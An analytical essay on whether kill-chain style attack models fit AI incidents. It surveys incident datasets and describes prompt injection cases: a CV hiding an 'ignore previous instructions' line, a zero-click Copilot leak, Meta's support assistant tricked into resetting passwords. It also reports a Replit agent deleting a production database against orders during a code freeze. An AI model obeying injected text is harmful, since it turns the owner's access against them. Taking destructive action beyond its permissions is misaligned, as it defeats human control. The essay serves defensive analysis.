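# Do staged attack models fit the ways AI systems fail?

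## What staged attack models are and what they were built for

A staged attack model divides an attack into phases that the attacker passes through on the way to a goal. Security teams use these models to decide where to put their defences and, after an incident, to work out where they could have stopped the attack. The best known is the kill chain, which divides a network intrusion into seven phases. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked for the US defence company Lockheed Martin, published it in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. AI systems can do harm in the way the kill chain describes, when someone attacks them or uses them in an attack. They can also do harm without an attacker, and it is much less clear how a model of intruders helps in those cases.

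### The espionage problem

The earliest threats to computer networks were mostly viruses and worms, programs that spread by themselves, and better antivirus software had considerably reduced that risk. By the mid-2000s some companies and government agencies faced well-funded groups, usually called advanced persistent threats, that ran intrusions by hand over years to obtain economic, proprietary or national security information. In the summer of 2005 the British and American authorities both issued alerts about emails, tailored to their recipients, that installed trojans (programs that look harmless but let an outsider in) to steal sensitive information. Business Week reported in 2008 that intruders had taken rocket designs from NASA and other government networks without anyone noticing.

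Patching and antivirus software did little against these groups, who could write their own malware and use zero-day exploits, which target flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Hutchins and colleagues also thought that incident responders were usually wrong to wait until an intruder was inside and to assume that a fixable flaw was to blame.

They proposed instead to study the intruders as well as the flaws. A group that comes back month after month reuses tools, servers and email accounts, because replacing them all each time would be impractical. So every attempt, even a failed one, gives the defender something to look for next time.

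The term "kill chain" comes from US military targeting, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces that list to a remark by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force Chief of Staff, in October 1996. Hutchins and colleagues kept the idea that one broken link interrupts the chain, but in their version the adversary has to complete the chain and the defender tries to break it.

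### One email, seven phases

On 3 March 2009, someone emailed five people about an upcoming American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. The sender impersonated someone who worked for the institute. All five recipients had received malicious emails of this type before. Lockheed Martin's incident response team noticed the attached PDF, tcnom.pdf, and analyzed it. Hutchins and colleagues sorted the team's findings into the seven phases.

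Reconnaissance is research on the target. The senders had chosen their five recipients, and their PDF contained a harmless document identical to one on the institute's website, so they had evidently searched the site for something the recipients would open. Weaponization means joining a trojan to an exploit in a file that someone might open. Along with the harmless document, the PDF held an encrypted installer and code that exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February but did not release a patch until 10 March. Delivery means sending the weapon to the target, in this case by email from a Yahoo account.

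In the exploitation phase, the intruder's code runs. If a recipient had opened the PDF, the code would have decrypted the installer, saved it to disk and started it while displaying the harmless document. Installation gives the intruder a lasting presence on the machine. The installer would have put a backdoor in the Internet Explorer folder under the name IEUpd.exe, presumably to pass for an updater. In the command and control phase, the backdoor contacts the intruder. This one would have sent regular signals to an outside server as valid web requests. Through such a channel, the intruder can work inside the network as if sitting at the keyboard.

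Intruders reach the seventh phase, actions on objectives, only after completing the earlier ones. In this phase they do what they came for. Usually they collect, encrypt and send out data, though they may also tamper with data, disable systems, or use the machine to reach others. In March 2009 the defences stopped the intruders before this phase, and the analysts entered "N/A" for it.

Much of this account is therefore reconstructed from the file. Hutchins and colleagues wanted analysts to reconstruct failed attacks in this way, because the parts that never ran may turn up again in the next attempt. Another email, about a missile defence conference, arrived a day later, on 4 March, with the same sending account, exploit and backdoor. A third came on 23 March with a new sender, new recipients, the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown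 to Microsoft and to the defenders. But it reached the webmail service from the same internet address as the 4 March email and carried the same backdoor. These overlaps let the team connect the three emails and stop the attack despite the new exploit.

In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Cloppert writes that in his team's experience, three or more attempts were a good sign of a single campaign if they shared fairly unusual features, across several phases, that an adversary would find hard to change. He gives no fixed threshold. The 2009 emails fit that description, which is unsurprising because the model's inventors chose them to illustrate it. The emails are good evidence that an intruder can fail by reusing such features, but three emails from one group cannot show how often intruders are that careless.

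The order of the phases is also looser than the word "chain" suggests. In an earlier six-stage version, published in SANS's *Security Intelligence*, Cloppert wrote that some phases may run in parallel and that the early ones can change places. He focused on how far the attacker had got, since the damage and the investigation both depend on it. His version had no separate installation phase and ended with exfiltration, the removal of data. The final phase of the 2011 model also includes sabotage.

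### How defenders used the phases

To turn the phases into a plan, Hutchins and colleagues made a table that pairs them with six verbs from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Each entry is a tool or practice that does one of these things at a given phase. The "destroy" column is empty in the original, so the version here omits it.

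| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line antivirus | Queuing | |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patching | Data execution prevention | | |
| Installation | Host intrusion detection | "chroot" jail | Antivirus | | |
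| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Quality of service | Honeypot |

A "chroot" jail confines a program to one part of a machine's file system. A tarpit answers an intruder's connections very slowly, a DNS redirect sends the backdoor's signals to an address the defender chooses, and a honeypot is a decoy system meant to waste the intruder's time.

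A company can use the table to decide which defences to buy next. If it has four at delivery and none at command and control, the gap is easy to see. The table can also track how well defences hold up over time. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders detected the weaponization and blocked the delivery, and found a zero-day exploit for which they had no defence. By March the group had changed its packaging and its delivery servers, which made both of those defences useless. By June the defenders could detect and block the attack at every stage from weaponization to command and control. All three attempts failed, so a count of successful break-ins would not have shown how thin the protection was in March.

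Other people soon applied the model to ordinary crime. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) covers the theft of data on as many as 110 million customers of Target, the American retailer. The thieves first sent infected emails to a refrigeration contractor and stole its login for Target's network. The committee's staff went through the seven phases and found at least one missed opportunity to stop the attack in each. For example, the contractor could have trained its employees to recognise such emails, and Target could have required its suppliers to give a second proof of identity at login. Nobody acted on several alerts from Target's security software as the thieves installed their malware. Near the end, a list of approved destinations could have stopped the thieves from sending the data to a server in Russia. The staff worked from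 press reports and outside analyses, with the benefit of hindsight, and acknowledge that the alerts may have looked like false alarms at the time.

MITRE ATT&CK is often mentioned alongside the kill chain, but it is a catalogue with no fixed order. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, drew up the first version in 2013 to describe what intruders do once inside a Windows network, and released it publicly in 2015 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). Its tactics are an intruder's short-term goals, such as getting hold of passwords, and its techniques are the ways of reaching them. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an intrusion need not include every tactic, because intruders change their goals as they go. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in the October 2026 edition, including new ones that involve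 AI.

### AI agents and three kinds of harm

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. It acts with whatever access its owner has given it, so anyone who can steer the agent can use that access too.

An attacker can steer an agent by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent will read so that it follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing in it separates the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's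 words. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

With an agent, more is at stake than a job interview. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even though the user never clicked on anything in the email. The email resembles the PDF of 2009, but it needed no trojan because its text was enough to make Copilot leak the data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of incidents that involve agents, classifies the case as a demonstration. It reserves the term "realized harm" for consequences that a real party suffered, and nobody has documented any harm to a Copilot customer.

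Both the CV and the Copilot email involve an adversary, so it is at least reasonable to ask whether the seven phases suit such attacks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses risk under the three headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last two don't require an attacker. Three kinds of harm are especially hard to fit into a staged model.

One-shot harm comes from a single output or action, with no earlier phase at which anyone could have interrupted it. For example, someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, the chatbot gives the wrong dose, and the person takes it. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the safety report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, lists misleading medical advice among the failures that no current combination of methods can eliminate.

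Emergent harm arises from interactions among people, models and organisations, even though no single part has failed or been attacked. Suppose two shops sell the same textbook and each lets an AI system set its price. One shop has a good reputation and tells its system to stay 10% above the competitor. The other wants to be cheaper and tells its system to stay 1% below. Each round of adjustments raises prices by about 9%, so after ten rounds students pay more than twice the original price, even though both systems followed their instructions.

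Harm can also come from benign users, who use an AI system for an ordinary purpose and intend no harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after being told repeatedly to leave things alone. There was no attacker, and Kumar and colleagues treat the loss of data as real.

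These kinds can overlap. The person who took the wrong dose was a benign user who suffered a one-shot harm. The two shops were benign users whose systems produced an emergent harm. The Replit deletion was also one-shot if nobody had a chance to step in before the agent ran the command. Inside Privacy notes that such chances may become rarer with agents because they act with more autonomy than earlier systems.

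Three other methods of analysis do not use a fixed series of phases. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals, some of which are alternatives and some of which must all be achieved. A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, whether or not an attacker is involved. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) models people, software and organisations as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and is used to find commands that would be unsafe and feedback that is missing.

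## What a staged model has to assume

The case Hutchins and colleagues make for the kill chain depends on at least six assumptions, which they do not list. All six are reasonable for the patient, well-funded intruders they were writing about. In other incidents some of the assumptions fail, and an analyst needs to know which ones before drawing conclusions from the phases.

The table gives each assumption as a yes-or-no question about an incident, with the answer for the emails of March 2009.

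| Assumption | Check | The emails of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Did a person, group or system pursue a harmful goal? | Yes. Someone posed as a colleague in the field to plant a backdoor. |
| Boundary | Did the adversary cross, or try to cross, a boundary that should have kept them out? | Yes. The senders wanted a backdoor inside the recipients' network. |
| Necessity | Would blocking any one phase have prevented the harm, with no other route to it? | Probably. Blocking the emails stopped these attempts, though the senders may have had other ways in. |
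| Time | Did anyone have time between phases to notice and act? | Yes. Nothing could run until a recipient opened the attachment. |
| Return | Has the adversary come back, or are they likely to, with something defenders could recognise? | Yes. Three emails in three weeks carried the same backdoor. |
| Reconstruction | Can investigators work out from the evidence how the earlier phases happened? | Yes, mostly from the attached files. |

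### Where the six assumptions come from

Hutchins and colleagues set out to study intruders as well as software flaws, so their method starts from an adversary with a goal. An analyst can answer yes to the adversary check without knowing who the adversary is. In *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) describe each step of an intrusion by its adversary, victim, tools and infrastructure, and they expect the adversary entry to be blank for most steps, at least at first. They still take it as an axiom that an adversary exists. This assumption is safe once someone has shown that the activity was malicious, but it doesn't help an analyst establish that.

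Hutchins and colleagues warn of a related danger. Their analysts collect indicators, pieces of information that describe an intrusion, such as a sender's address, and use each one to search for more. If an indicator is wrong, the searches that follow go wrong too, and analysts may then apply the method to the wrong kind of intruder, "or to benign activity altogether". The warning is about bad indicators, not accidents or faulty software in general, but an analyst who starts from an accident can make much the same mistake. Cloppert, in the SANS article, says that reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from normal activity, since it may consist of browsing a website and downloading PDFs. Someone already looking for an attack can therefore mistake an ordinary visitor for an attacker in the first phase.

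There is some evidence that a staged model affects what its users look for. In *Cybersecurity in practice*, Muller (2024) argues that the kill chain gives analysts ready-made categories, which shape what they recognise as a threat and how they respond. The argument draws on observation inside cybersecurity organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain, and on interviews in several other countries. The study does not measure how often analysts mistake a harmless event for an attack.

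The boundary assumption comes from the 2011 definition of an intrusion. The aggressor has to develop a payload "to breach a trusted boundary", establish a presence on the other side and act from there. This assumes an inside that the defenders trust and an adversary who starts outside it. An employee who copies files that the company lets them open does not cross such a boundary.

Necessity is the strongest of the six assumptions. Hutchins and colleagues write that the adversary must get through every stage, and that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Whether this holds for a given incident depends partly on what the attacker would have done if one stage had been blocked. It holds only if the attacker would have had no other way to do the harm.

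Hutchins and colleagues never state the assumption about time outright, but it was a natural one to make about the intruders they studied. These groups' malware needed a person to operate it, and people are slow. Cloppert points out that someone has to be there to respond when a backdoor connects to its operators, and that intruders take time off. But a few groups responded so quickly that Cloppert suspected they worked in shifts.

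The assumption that adversaries return with the same tools is economic, since replacing everything each time would cost too much. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that adversaries who reuse tools have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to conventional wisdom at the time. But they leave the modelling of intruders' costs and benefits to future research, so their claim about reuse is based on what their team had seen. It could weaken if new tools became much cheaper to make.

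Finally, most detections reveal only part of a single phase, and analysts have to work out the rest. Hutchins and colleagues let them assume that all earlier phases succeeded. If analysts find a backdoor on a machine, for example, something must have delivered it, and they should look for the source, such as an email. This inference depends on the assumption that every phase is necessary, because an attacker who skips a phase leaves no evidence of it. Evidence of phases that did happen can also be missing. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that some intruders now stay hidden in edge devices, the equipment where a network meets the internet, which typically lacks standard monitoring data.

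### The arithmetic of a chain

The case for counting phases is partly a matter of probability. Let p₁ be the attacker's chance of completing the first phase, p₂ the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

All the probabilities used below are illustrative. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for real attacks.

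If each of the seven phases succeeds with probability 0.8, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. If the defenders halve the attacker's chance at any one phase, to 0.4, the overall chance also halves, to about 0.105. "Just one mitigation" is enough only if it reduces the attacker's chance at one phase to zero, and few defences are that reliable, since even a patch, for instance, doesn't fix a flaw that nobody has reported.

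The same calculation can start from the defenders' side. Suppose they have a 0.3 chance of stopping the attack at each phase where they can intervene. The share of attacks that get through then depends heavily on the number of those phases.

| Opportunities to stop the attack | Share of attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 7 | 8% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 1 | 70% |

Seven mediocre defences in a row do as well as a single defence that stops 92% of attacks. This is probably the best argument for dividing an attack into phases, because mediocre defences are much easier to get.

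The benefit of defending several phases depends on each phase giving the defenders an independent chance to stop the attack. If all seven defences rely on the same antivirus product, and that product either recognises the attacker's malware or doesn't, an attack that gets past the first defence will get past the rest. In this extreme case, if the product misses 70% of attacks, 70% get through however many phases there are. A table that lists a defence for every phase can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

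Skipping phases has a similar effect. Suppose the attack above has seven phases, each with a 0.8 chance of success, and the defenders halve the attacker's chance at the exploitation phase. An attacker who has stolen a valid password may be able to skip that phase. If the other six are unchanged, their chance of success is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The defenders' improvement doesn't help against this attacker, who has a better chance than the original attacker had before it. An attacker who also doesn't need malware can skip the installation phase too, which raises the chance to about 0.33.

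Speed matters because people can't act on a phase that is over before they have read the alert. Suppose the last four of the seven phases run together in a few seconds, and the defenders depend on people to respond. They then have at most one opportunity to stop the attack during those four phases. With one, they have four opportunities in total instead of seven, and 24% of attacks get through. With none, they have three, and 34% get through. This doesn't affect automatic defences, such as filters and patches.

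Some gaps between phases have shrunk this far. Often one group of criminals breaks into a network and a second group uses the access, for example to lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. SecurityWeek adds that the hand-off may be automated, because the first group can deliver the second group's malware itself instead of advertising the access on a forum.

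But those 22 seconds cover only one gap in the attack. In the same year, the median time intruders spent in a network before being discovered rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean operatives working in IT jobs. An analyst therefore has to ask how much time defenders have at each gap, because a single intrusion can leave them two weeks at one and less than half a minute at another.

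In *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Malone says that defenders win if they can detect and remove an intruder in less time than the intruder needs to reach the objective. Malone, who simulated attacks for a living, gives rough times for each stage of a sophisticated attack once the attacker is inside. Moving into a restricted part of the network takes about 4 hours, and studying the target systems takes between a week and three months. The shortest times add up to about 24 days, of which the attacker spends 21 on research and on building malware for the target. The attacker builds the malware offline, where the defenders can't see it. The final step, in which the malware does its damage, takes one second, so a defender who first notices the attack then has no time to prevent the damage.

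Everything so far concerns a single attempt, but the intruders of 2011 made many. If 8% of attempts get through and the defenders learn nothing, an adversary who tries ten times has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders instead study the first attempt and raise their chance of stopping later ones from 0.3 to 0.5 at each phase, fewer than 1% of the later attempts get through, and the adversary's chance over all ten falls to about 14%. Most of the protection here comes from learning, which is why Hutchins and colleagues cared so much about analysing attacks that had already failed. The defenders get none of this benefit against an attacker who comes only once or who changes everything between attempts.

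### Objections from within computer security

Security specialists were arguing about these assumptions, much of it about insiders, well before anyone had to defend an AI agent. In 2013 Patrick Reidy, then the FBI's chief information security officer, described the typical insider case as "authorized users doing authorized things for malicious purposes". Reidy had reviewed 20 years of espionage cases, and Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* reports that none of the spies had needed hacking tools or extra privileges. Each case had an adversary, but no boundary to breach and little for antivirus software to find. Reidy thought the kill chain was excellent for external attacks but didn't quite work for insiders.

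Giora Engel criticised the model more broadly in 2014, in Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*. Engel objected that six of the seven phases describe getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh covers months of work and thousands of small steps inside the network. The model also centres on malware, although an intruder may log in remotely without any. Engel thought it encouraged companies to keep spending on the perimeter when a determined attacker would always get past it. Engel recommended focusing on the seventh phase, with systems that detect changes in how users and computers behave.

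Some of this is unfair to the 2011 paper. Engel says that defenders can do nothing directly about the first three phases, but the team at Lockheed Martin blocked attacks at delivery and used traces of weaponization to link one email to another. Engel also says the model leaves out social engineering (tricking people), but Hutchins and colleagues allow for intruders who exploit the users themselves. The complaint about the seventh phase is harder to answer, because a single row covering months of activity gives defenders very little help in deciding where to look.

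Sean Mason, who had directed incident response at General Electric, replied late that year in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* (Mason, 2014). He accepts that the objections are "technically correct" but thinks users can adapt the model. Some teams had already divided the seventh phase into smaller steps. He argues that an insider, like an outside attacker, does reconnaissance, exploits weak controls, possibly installs software and certainly acts on an objective.

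That leaves at most four phases, or three if the insider installs nothing, because weaponization, delivery, and command and control drop out. On the illustrative figures above, 24% or 34% of such attacks would get through instead of 8%. Even those figures are generous to the defenders, since someone using their own account is harder to spot. Mason is right that the phases can describe an insider, but they help a defender less against an insider than against an outsider, which was a large part of the objection.

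Hutchins and colleagues cite two earlier approaches that divide insider attacks into phases, both from 2009. Duran and colleagues matched countermeasures to a malicious insider's progress, and Willison and Siponen adapted a crime-prevention method that follows a crime from the offender's point of view. So the insider problem counts against the boundary assumption and the particular seven phases more than against staged models in general.

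Adding or removing phases doesn't help with accidents either. Just under a quarter of the insider incidents Reidy described were accidents, caused by employees who meant no harm. At the FBI, these accidents took up 35% of the insider threat team's time. Nobody in this debate proposed a chain for them, and it is hard to see what its last phase would be, since there was no objective to act on.

The other long-running objection was that attackers do not move in a straight line. They break into one machine, look around, break into another, and start again. Malone addressed this by adding two more chains to the original. In the first, the attacker explores the network and gains access to the target systems. In the second, the attacker studies those systems and tampers with them, for example to redirect bank transfers. The talk also offered two alternatives to the line, a spiral in which the attacker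 repeats the same steps and a tree in which the attacker tries several routes, some of which fail.

The most thorough revision is the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols designed in 2017 for a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. He developed it using attacks by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model combines Lockheed Martin's phases with tactics from MITRE ATT&CK into 18 phases, which cover what the attacker does inside the network as well as the way in. Attackers may skip or repeat phases, and Pols noticed that an attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the defences there. It is therefore better to layer defences at the phases that attacks use most often, or cannot do without, than to try to stop every attack as early as possible.

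The Unified Kill Chain fits many more attacks than the original does, but its 18 phases are not compulsory, so an analyst shouldn't multiply the success probabilities of all of them. If every phase were compulsory and had a 0.8 chance of success, an attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time. To use the product formula, an analyst first has to find out which phases a given attacker can't avoid, which the model alone doesn't show.

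Hutchins later moved in the same direction. While both worked at Meta, Nimmo and Hutchins wrote *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), which proposes a ten-phase chain for scams, influence campaigns, harassment and espionage. They call the phases modular because not every operator goes through all of them. They write that breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation", but that defenders have to break many to disrupt it comprehensively. They keep some of the older idea, though, and also write that disrupting one tactic can disrupt an entire operation.

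### Which assumptions a staged model can drop

These revisions show fairly clearly which assumptions belong only to the 2011 version. A staged model does not have to assume a trusted boundary. Nimmo and Hutchins apply theirs to harassment on social media, where the target may be using a platform open to anyone, and Caltagirone and colleagues count insiders among their adversaries. A staged model also does not have to assume that the adversary will come back. Caltagirone and colleagues accept that some attackers run "smash and grab" operations and do not care if they lose access afterwards.

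A staged model can also do without a fixed list of phases. Caltagirone and colleagues found no set of phases that experts agree on for all malicious activity, so they let users of their model define their own. Without a fixed list, analysts who find a backdoor can still look for what came before it, but they can't assume they know which phases those were. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to activity that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, so a phase that doesn't meet that standard is left out of the analysis.

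Only a much weaker version of the necessity assumption remains. Caltagirone and colleagues take it as an axiom that every malicious activity has at least two phases, which must succeed in order. At minimum, they say, the attacker identifies a victim and then does something to them, and identifying a victim could be as simple as picking an internet address at random. By that definition, almost any deliberate harm has phases, including a single abusive message, because the sender had to choose a recipient. But a defender can hardly intervene in the choice of a random address. A staged model is useful in practice only if a defender can detect or block at least one of the earlier phases.

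A staged model has to assume there is time to act between phases only if people are meant to intervene then. The definition sets no minimum duration, because a sequence that takes one second is still a sequence. A company that relies on defences set up in advance doesn't need this assumption, and neither does an investigator who only wants to know what happened.

The one assumption that all these models keep is that there is an adversary. Nimmo and Hutchins cover an unusually wide range of activity, yet they define an operation as the work of a threat actor "with the apparent intent of causing harm", and they say their model is not designed to analyze organic social movements. If the answer to the adversary check is no, an analyst can still put the events in order and may well find one that somebody could have prevented. But nobody was trying to get through those events, so the analyst cannot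 use them to estimate an attacker's chances or expect the same tools to appear next time.

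## How many recorded AI incidents have an attacker

The adversary check is whether a person, group or system pursued a harmful goal. Several research groups have compiled sets of dozens, hundreds or thousands of AI incidents to which this check can be applied. The share with an attacker, or with someone who meant harm, ranges from under a tenth to just over half. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in what each group collected and how it defined intent.

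### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' registry, with data up to September 2026, is the most useful collection for this purpose because its labels separate attacks from failures that had no adversary. It covers events in which an AI agent or autonomous machine acted, became a target, produced output that a person acted on, or went through a security test. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that established the event. The team excluded another 52 leads that had no such source.

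One curator then labelled each record by how the event became public and by whether a real party suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

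Of the 184 realized harms, 92 (50%) came from attacks, 87 (47%) had no adversary, and five came from researchers' work. In one of those five, a demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

Counting all 487 records gives a very different result, with 81% involving an attack, an attempt or a weakness that an attacker could use. But most of those records are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone, so the realized cases are the better guide for choosing how to analyse harm.

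In 43 of the 87 harms without an adversary, the system was a robot or vehicle that did not use generative AI. Among incidents in which generative AI agents themselves acted, there were 44 realized attacks and 34 realized failures with no adversary, one of which was the Replit deletion. Attackers are therefore slightly more common among the newer systems.

In another 36 records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of these led to realized harm. At least 20 of the 31 were attacks. One was a research demonstration, and at most 10 had no adversary, because all but 10 of the 87 harms without an adversary are in the records in which an agent acted. The person who acted may have been a victim who trusted the output or an attacker who used it.

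A newer count has far fewer attackers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The paper includes a case only if an agent built on a language model took an action through a tool, which excludes robots and people who acted on an AI system's advice. That rule can't explain the whole difference, because the closest group in the registry still has more attacks (44) than failures (34). The rest probably comes from where each team searched and how it classified incidents.

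The registry splits more evenly between failures with and without an attacker, but a test made up only of attacks would still miss a large share of them. InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 1,054 cases, each combining one of 17 tools a user might give an agent with one of 62 attacks. In every case, the attacker's instruction is in text that a tool returns to the agent. Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent with their registry and found that its cases represent three of the registry's twelve kinds of system and none of its 92 failures without an adversary.

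InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so a company that tested its agent only on InjecAgent would learn nothing about whether the agent might delete a database during ordinary work. To find out, the company would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the systems it works on, without including any hostile text.

### Collections that go beyond agents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms from AI systems of every kind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents in the database at the time and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. These include three in which people on social media manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Another two involved hacking. In one, someone fooled a biometric check, and in the other, someone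 stole cryptocurrency. In a sixth incident, someone used AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official.

The last two are doubtful cases because Williams and Yampolskiy treated the AI system itself as the malicious party. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, bots on Wikipedia made competing edits on behalf of their creators. Without those two, the count is six in 92.

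The balance has shifted since then. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the database's reports. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents and labels about half of them "intentional". That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Over a similar period, reports about systems that generate video, voices or images grew to around half of the total, which probably explains much of the rise in the intentional share.

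The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because Williams and Yampolskiy looked for malice, whereas the tracker counts harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If a company deliberately programs a system to be biased, the tracker counts the harm as intentional even though nobody attacked the system.

An earlier snapshot on the AI Incident Database suggests how much difference this makes. Of its 988 incidents, 416 are intentional. But a human is the main cause in only 281 of the 988, and 8 more have an unclear or other cause. So at least 127 of the intentional incidents have the AI system labeled as the main cause. The definition can't explain the yearly rise, though, because the tracker applies the same one to every year.

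Two larger studies came out in late 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database with two other public collections to get 9,001 incidents. It classified 43% under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found a much smaller role for misuse. They gave each incident one main failure:

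| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In the first row, for example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. An example from the third is a school's weapons detector that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police then handcuffed the student.

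Both studies draw most of their incidents from the OECD's monitor of news reports, so the gap between 43% and 22% probably has more to do with their subjects and labels than with their source. Allmendinger and colleagues classified incidents by the kind of risk that had materialised, while Jiao and colleagues classified them by the failure closest to the harm and counted only one failure per incident. Among the 447 incidents of sexualization or sexual exploitation that Jiao and colleagues found, the most common main failure was a violation of contextual norms (138), ahead of malicious use (100). Somebody presumably meant to do harm in many of the 138 as well, so the study's overall total of 228 malicious-use incidents is likely to be an undercount of incidents with an adversary.

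It can also be hard to tell from an incident's report whether there was an adversary. Two of the study's coders independently labelled 150 of the incidents. Their agreement on the main failure was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. One of the two distinctions the coders found hardest was between malicious and merely improper use, which is very close to the adversary check.

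### Intent without intrusion

An incident can have an adversary and still look nothing like the intrusions of 2009. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. The app worked as designed, so the students didn't need to break into it, and the girls they targeted had never used it.

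The takeover of Instagram accounts in April 2026 was a different kind of attack. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, hackers got past the identity check that protected the accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. Meta could have stopped them at that boundary.

The Almendralejo case had no such boundary. The app's maker could have refused to produce images of identifiable people, and the messaging services might have limited their spread, but neither measure keeps an intruder out of a system.

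The same is true of most fraud that involves AI. When a scammer clones someone's voice and phones a relative to ask for money, the voice generator works as it does for everyone else. The scammer intends harm but has not breached the AI system. Allmendinger and colleagues have one category for attacks on an AI system and others for the use of AI to harm people. They count a case as misuse if the system "worked as designed but was turned to harm".

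Of the 988 incidents in the snapshot, 283 fall under malicious actors and misuse. Of these, 193 involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 84 involve disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns, and six involve cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Attacks on AI systems themselves fall under a separate category, privacy and security, which has 76 incidents and also includes leaks of personal data.

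At most 82 of the 988 incidents, or 8%, therefore have a label that could mean an intrusion, compared with the 42% labelled intentional. The true number of intrusions may be somewhat higher, because each incident has only one such label and a fraud that began with a break-in may be labelled only as fraud.

Roughly half of the incidents in each collection were deliberate, but the two collections largely cover different incidents. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their registry, whereas deepfake video is the most common purpose of the AI systems in the MIT tracker. An analyst who works on agents should therefore use the registry's figure, and should not cite the tracker's as evidence that half of all AI incidents suit a kill chain.

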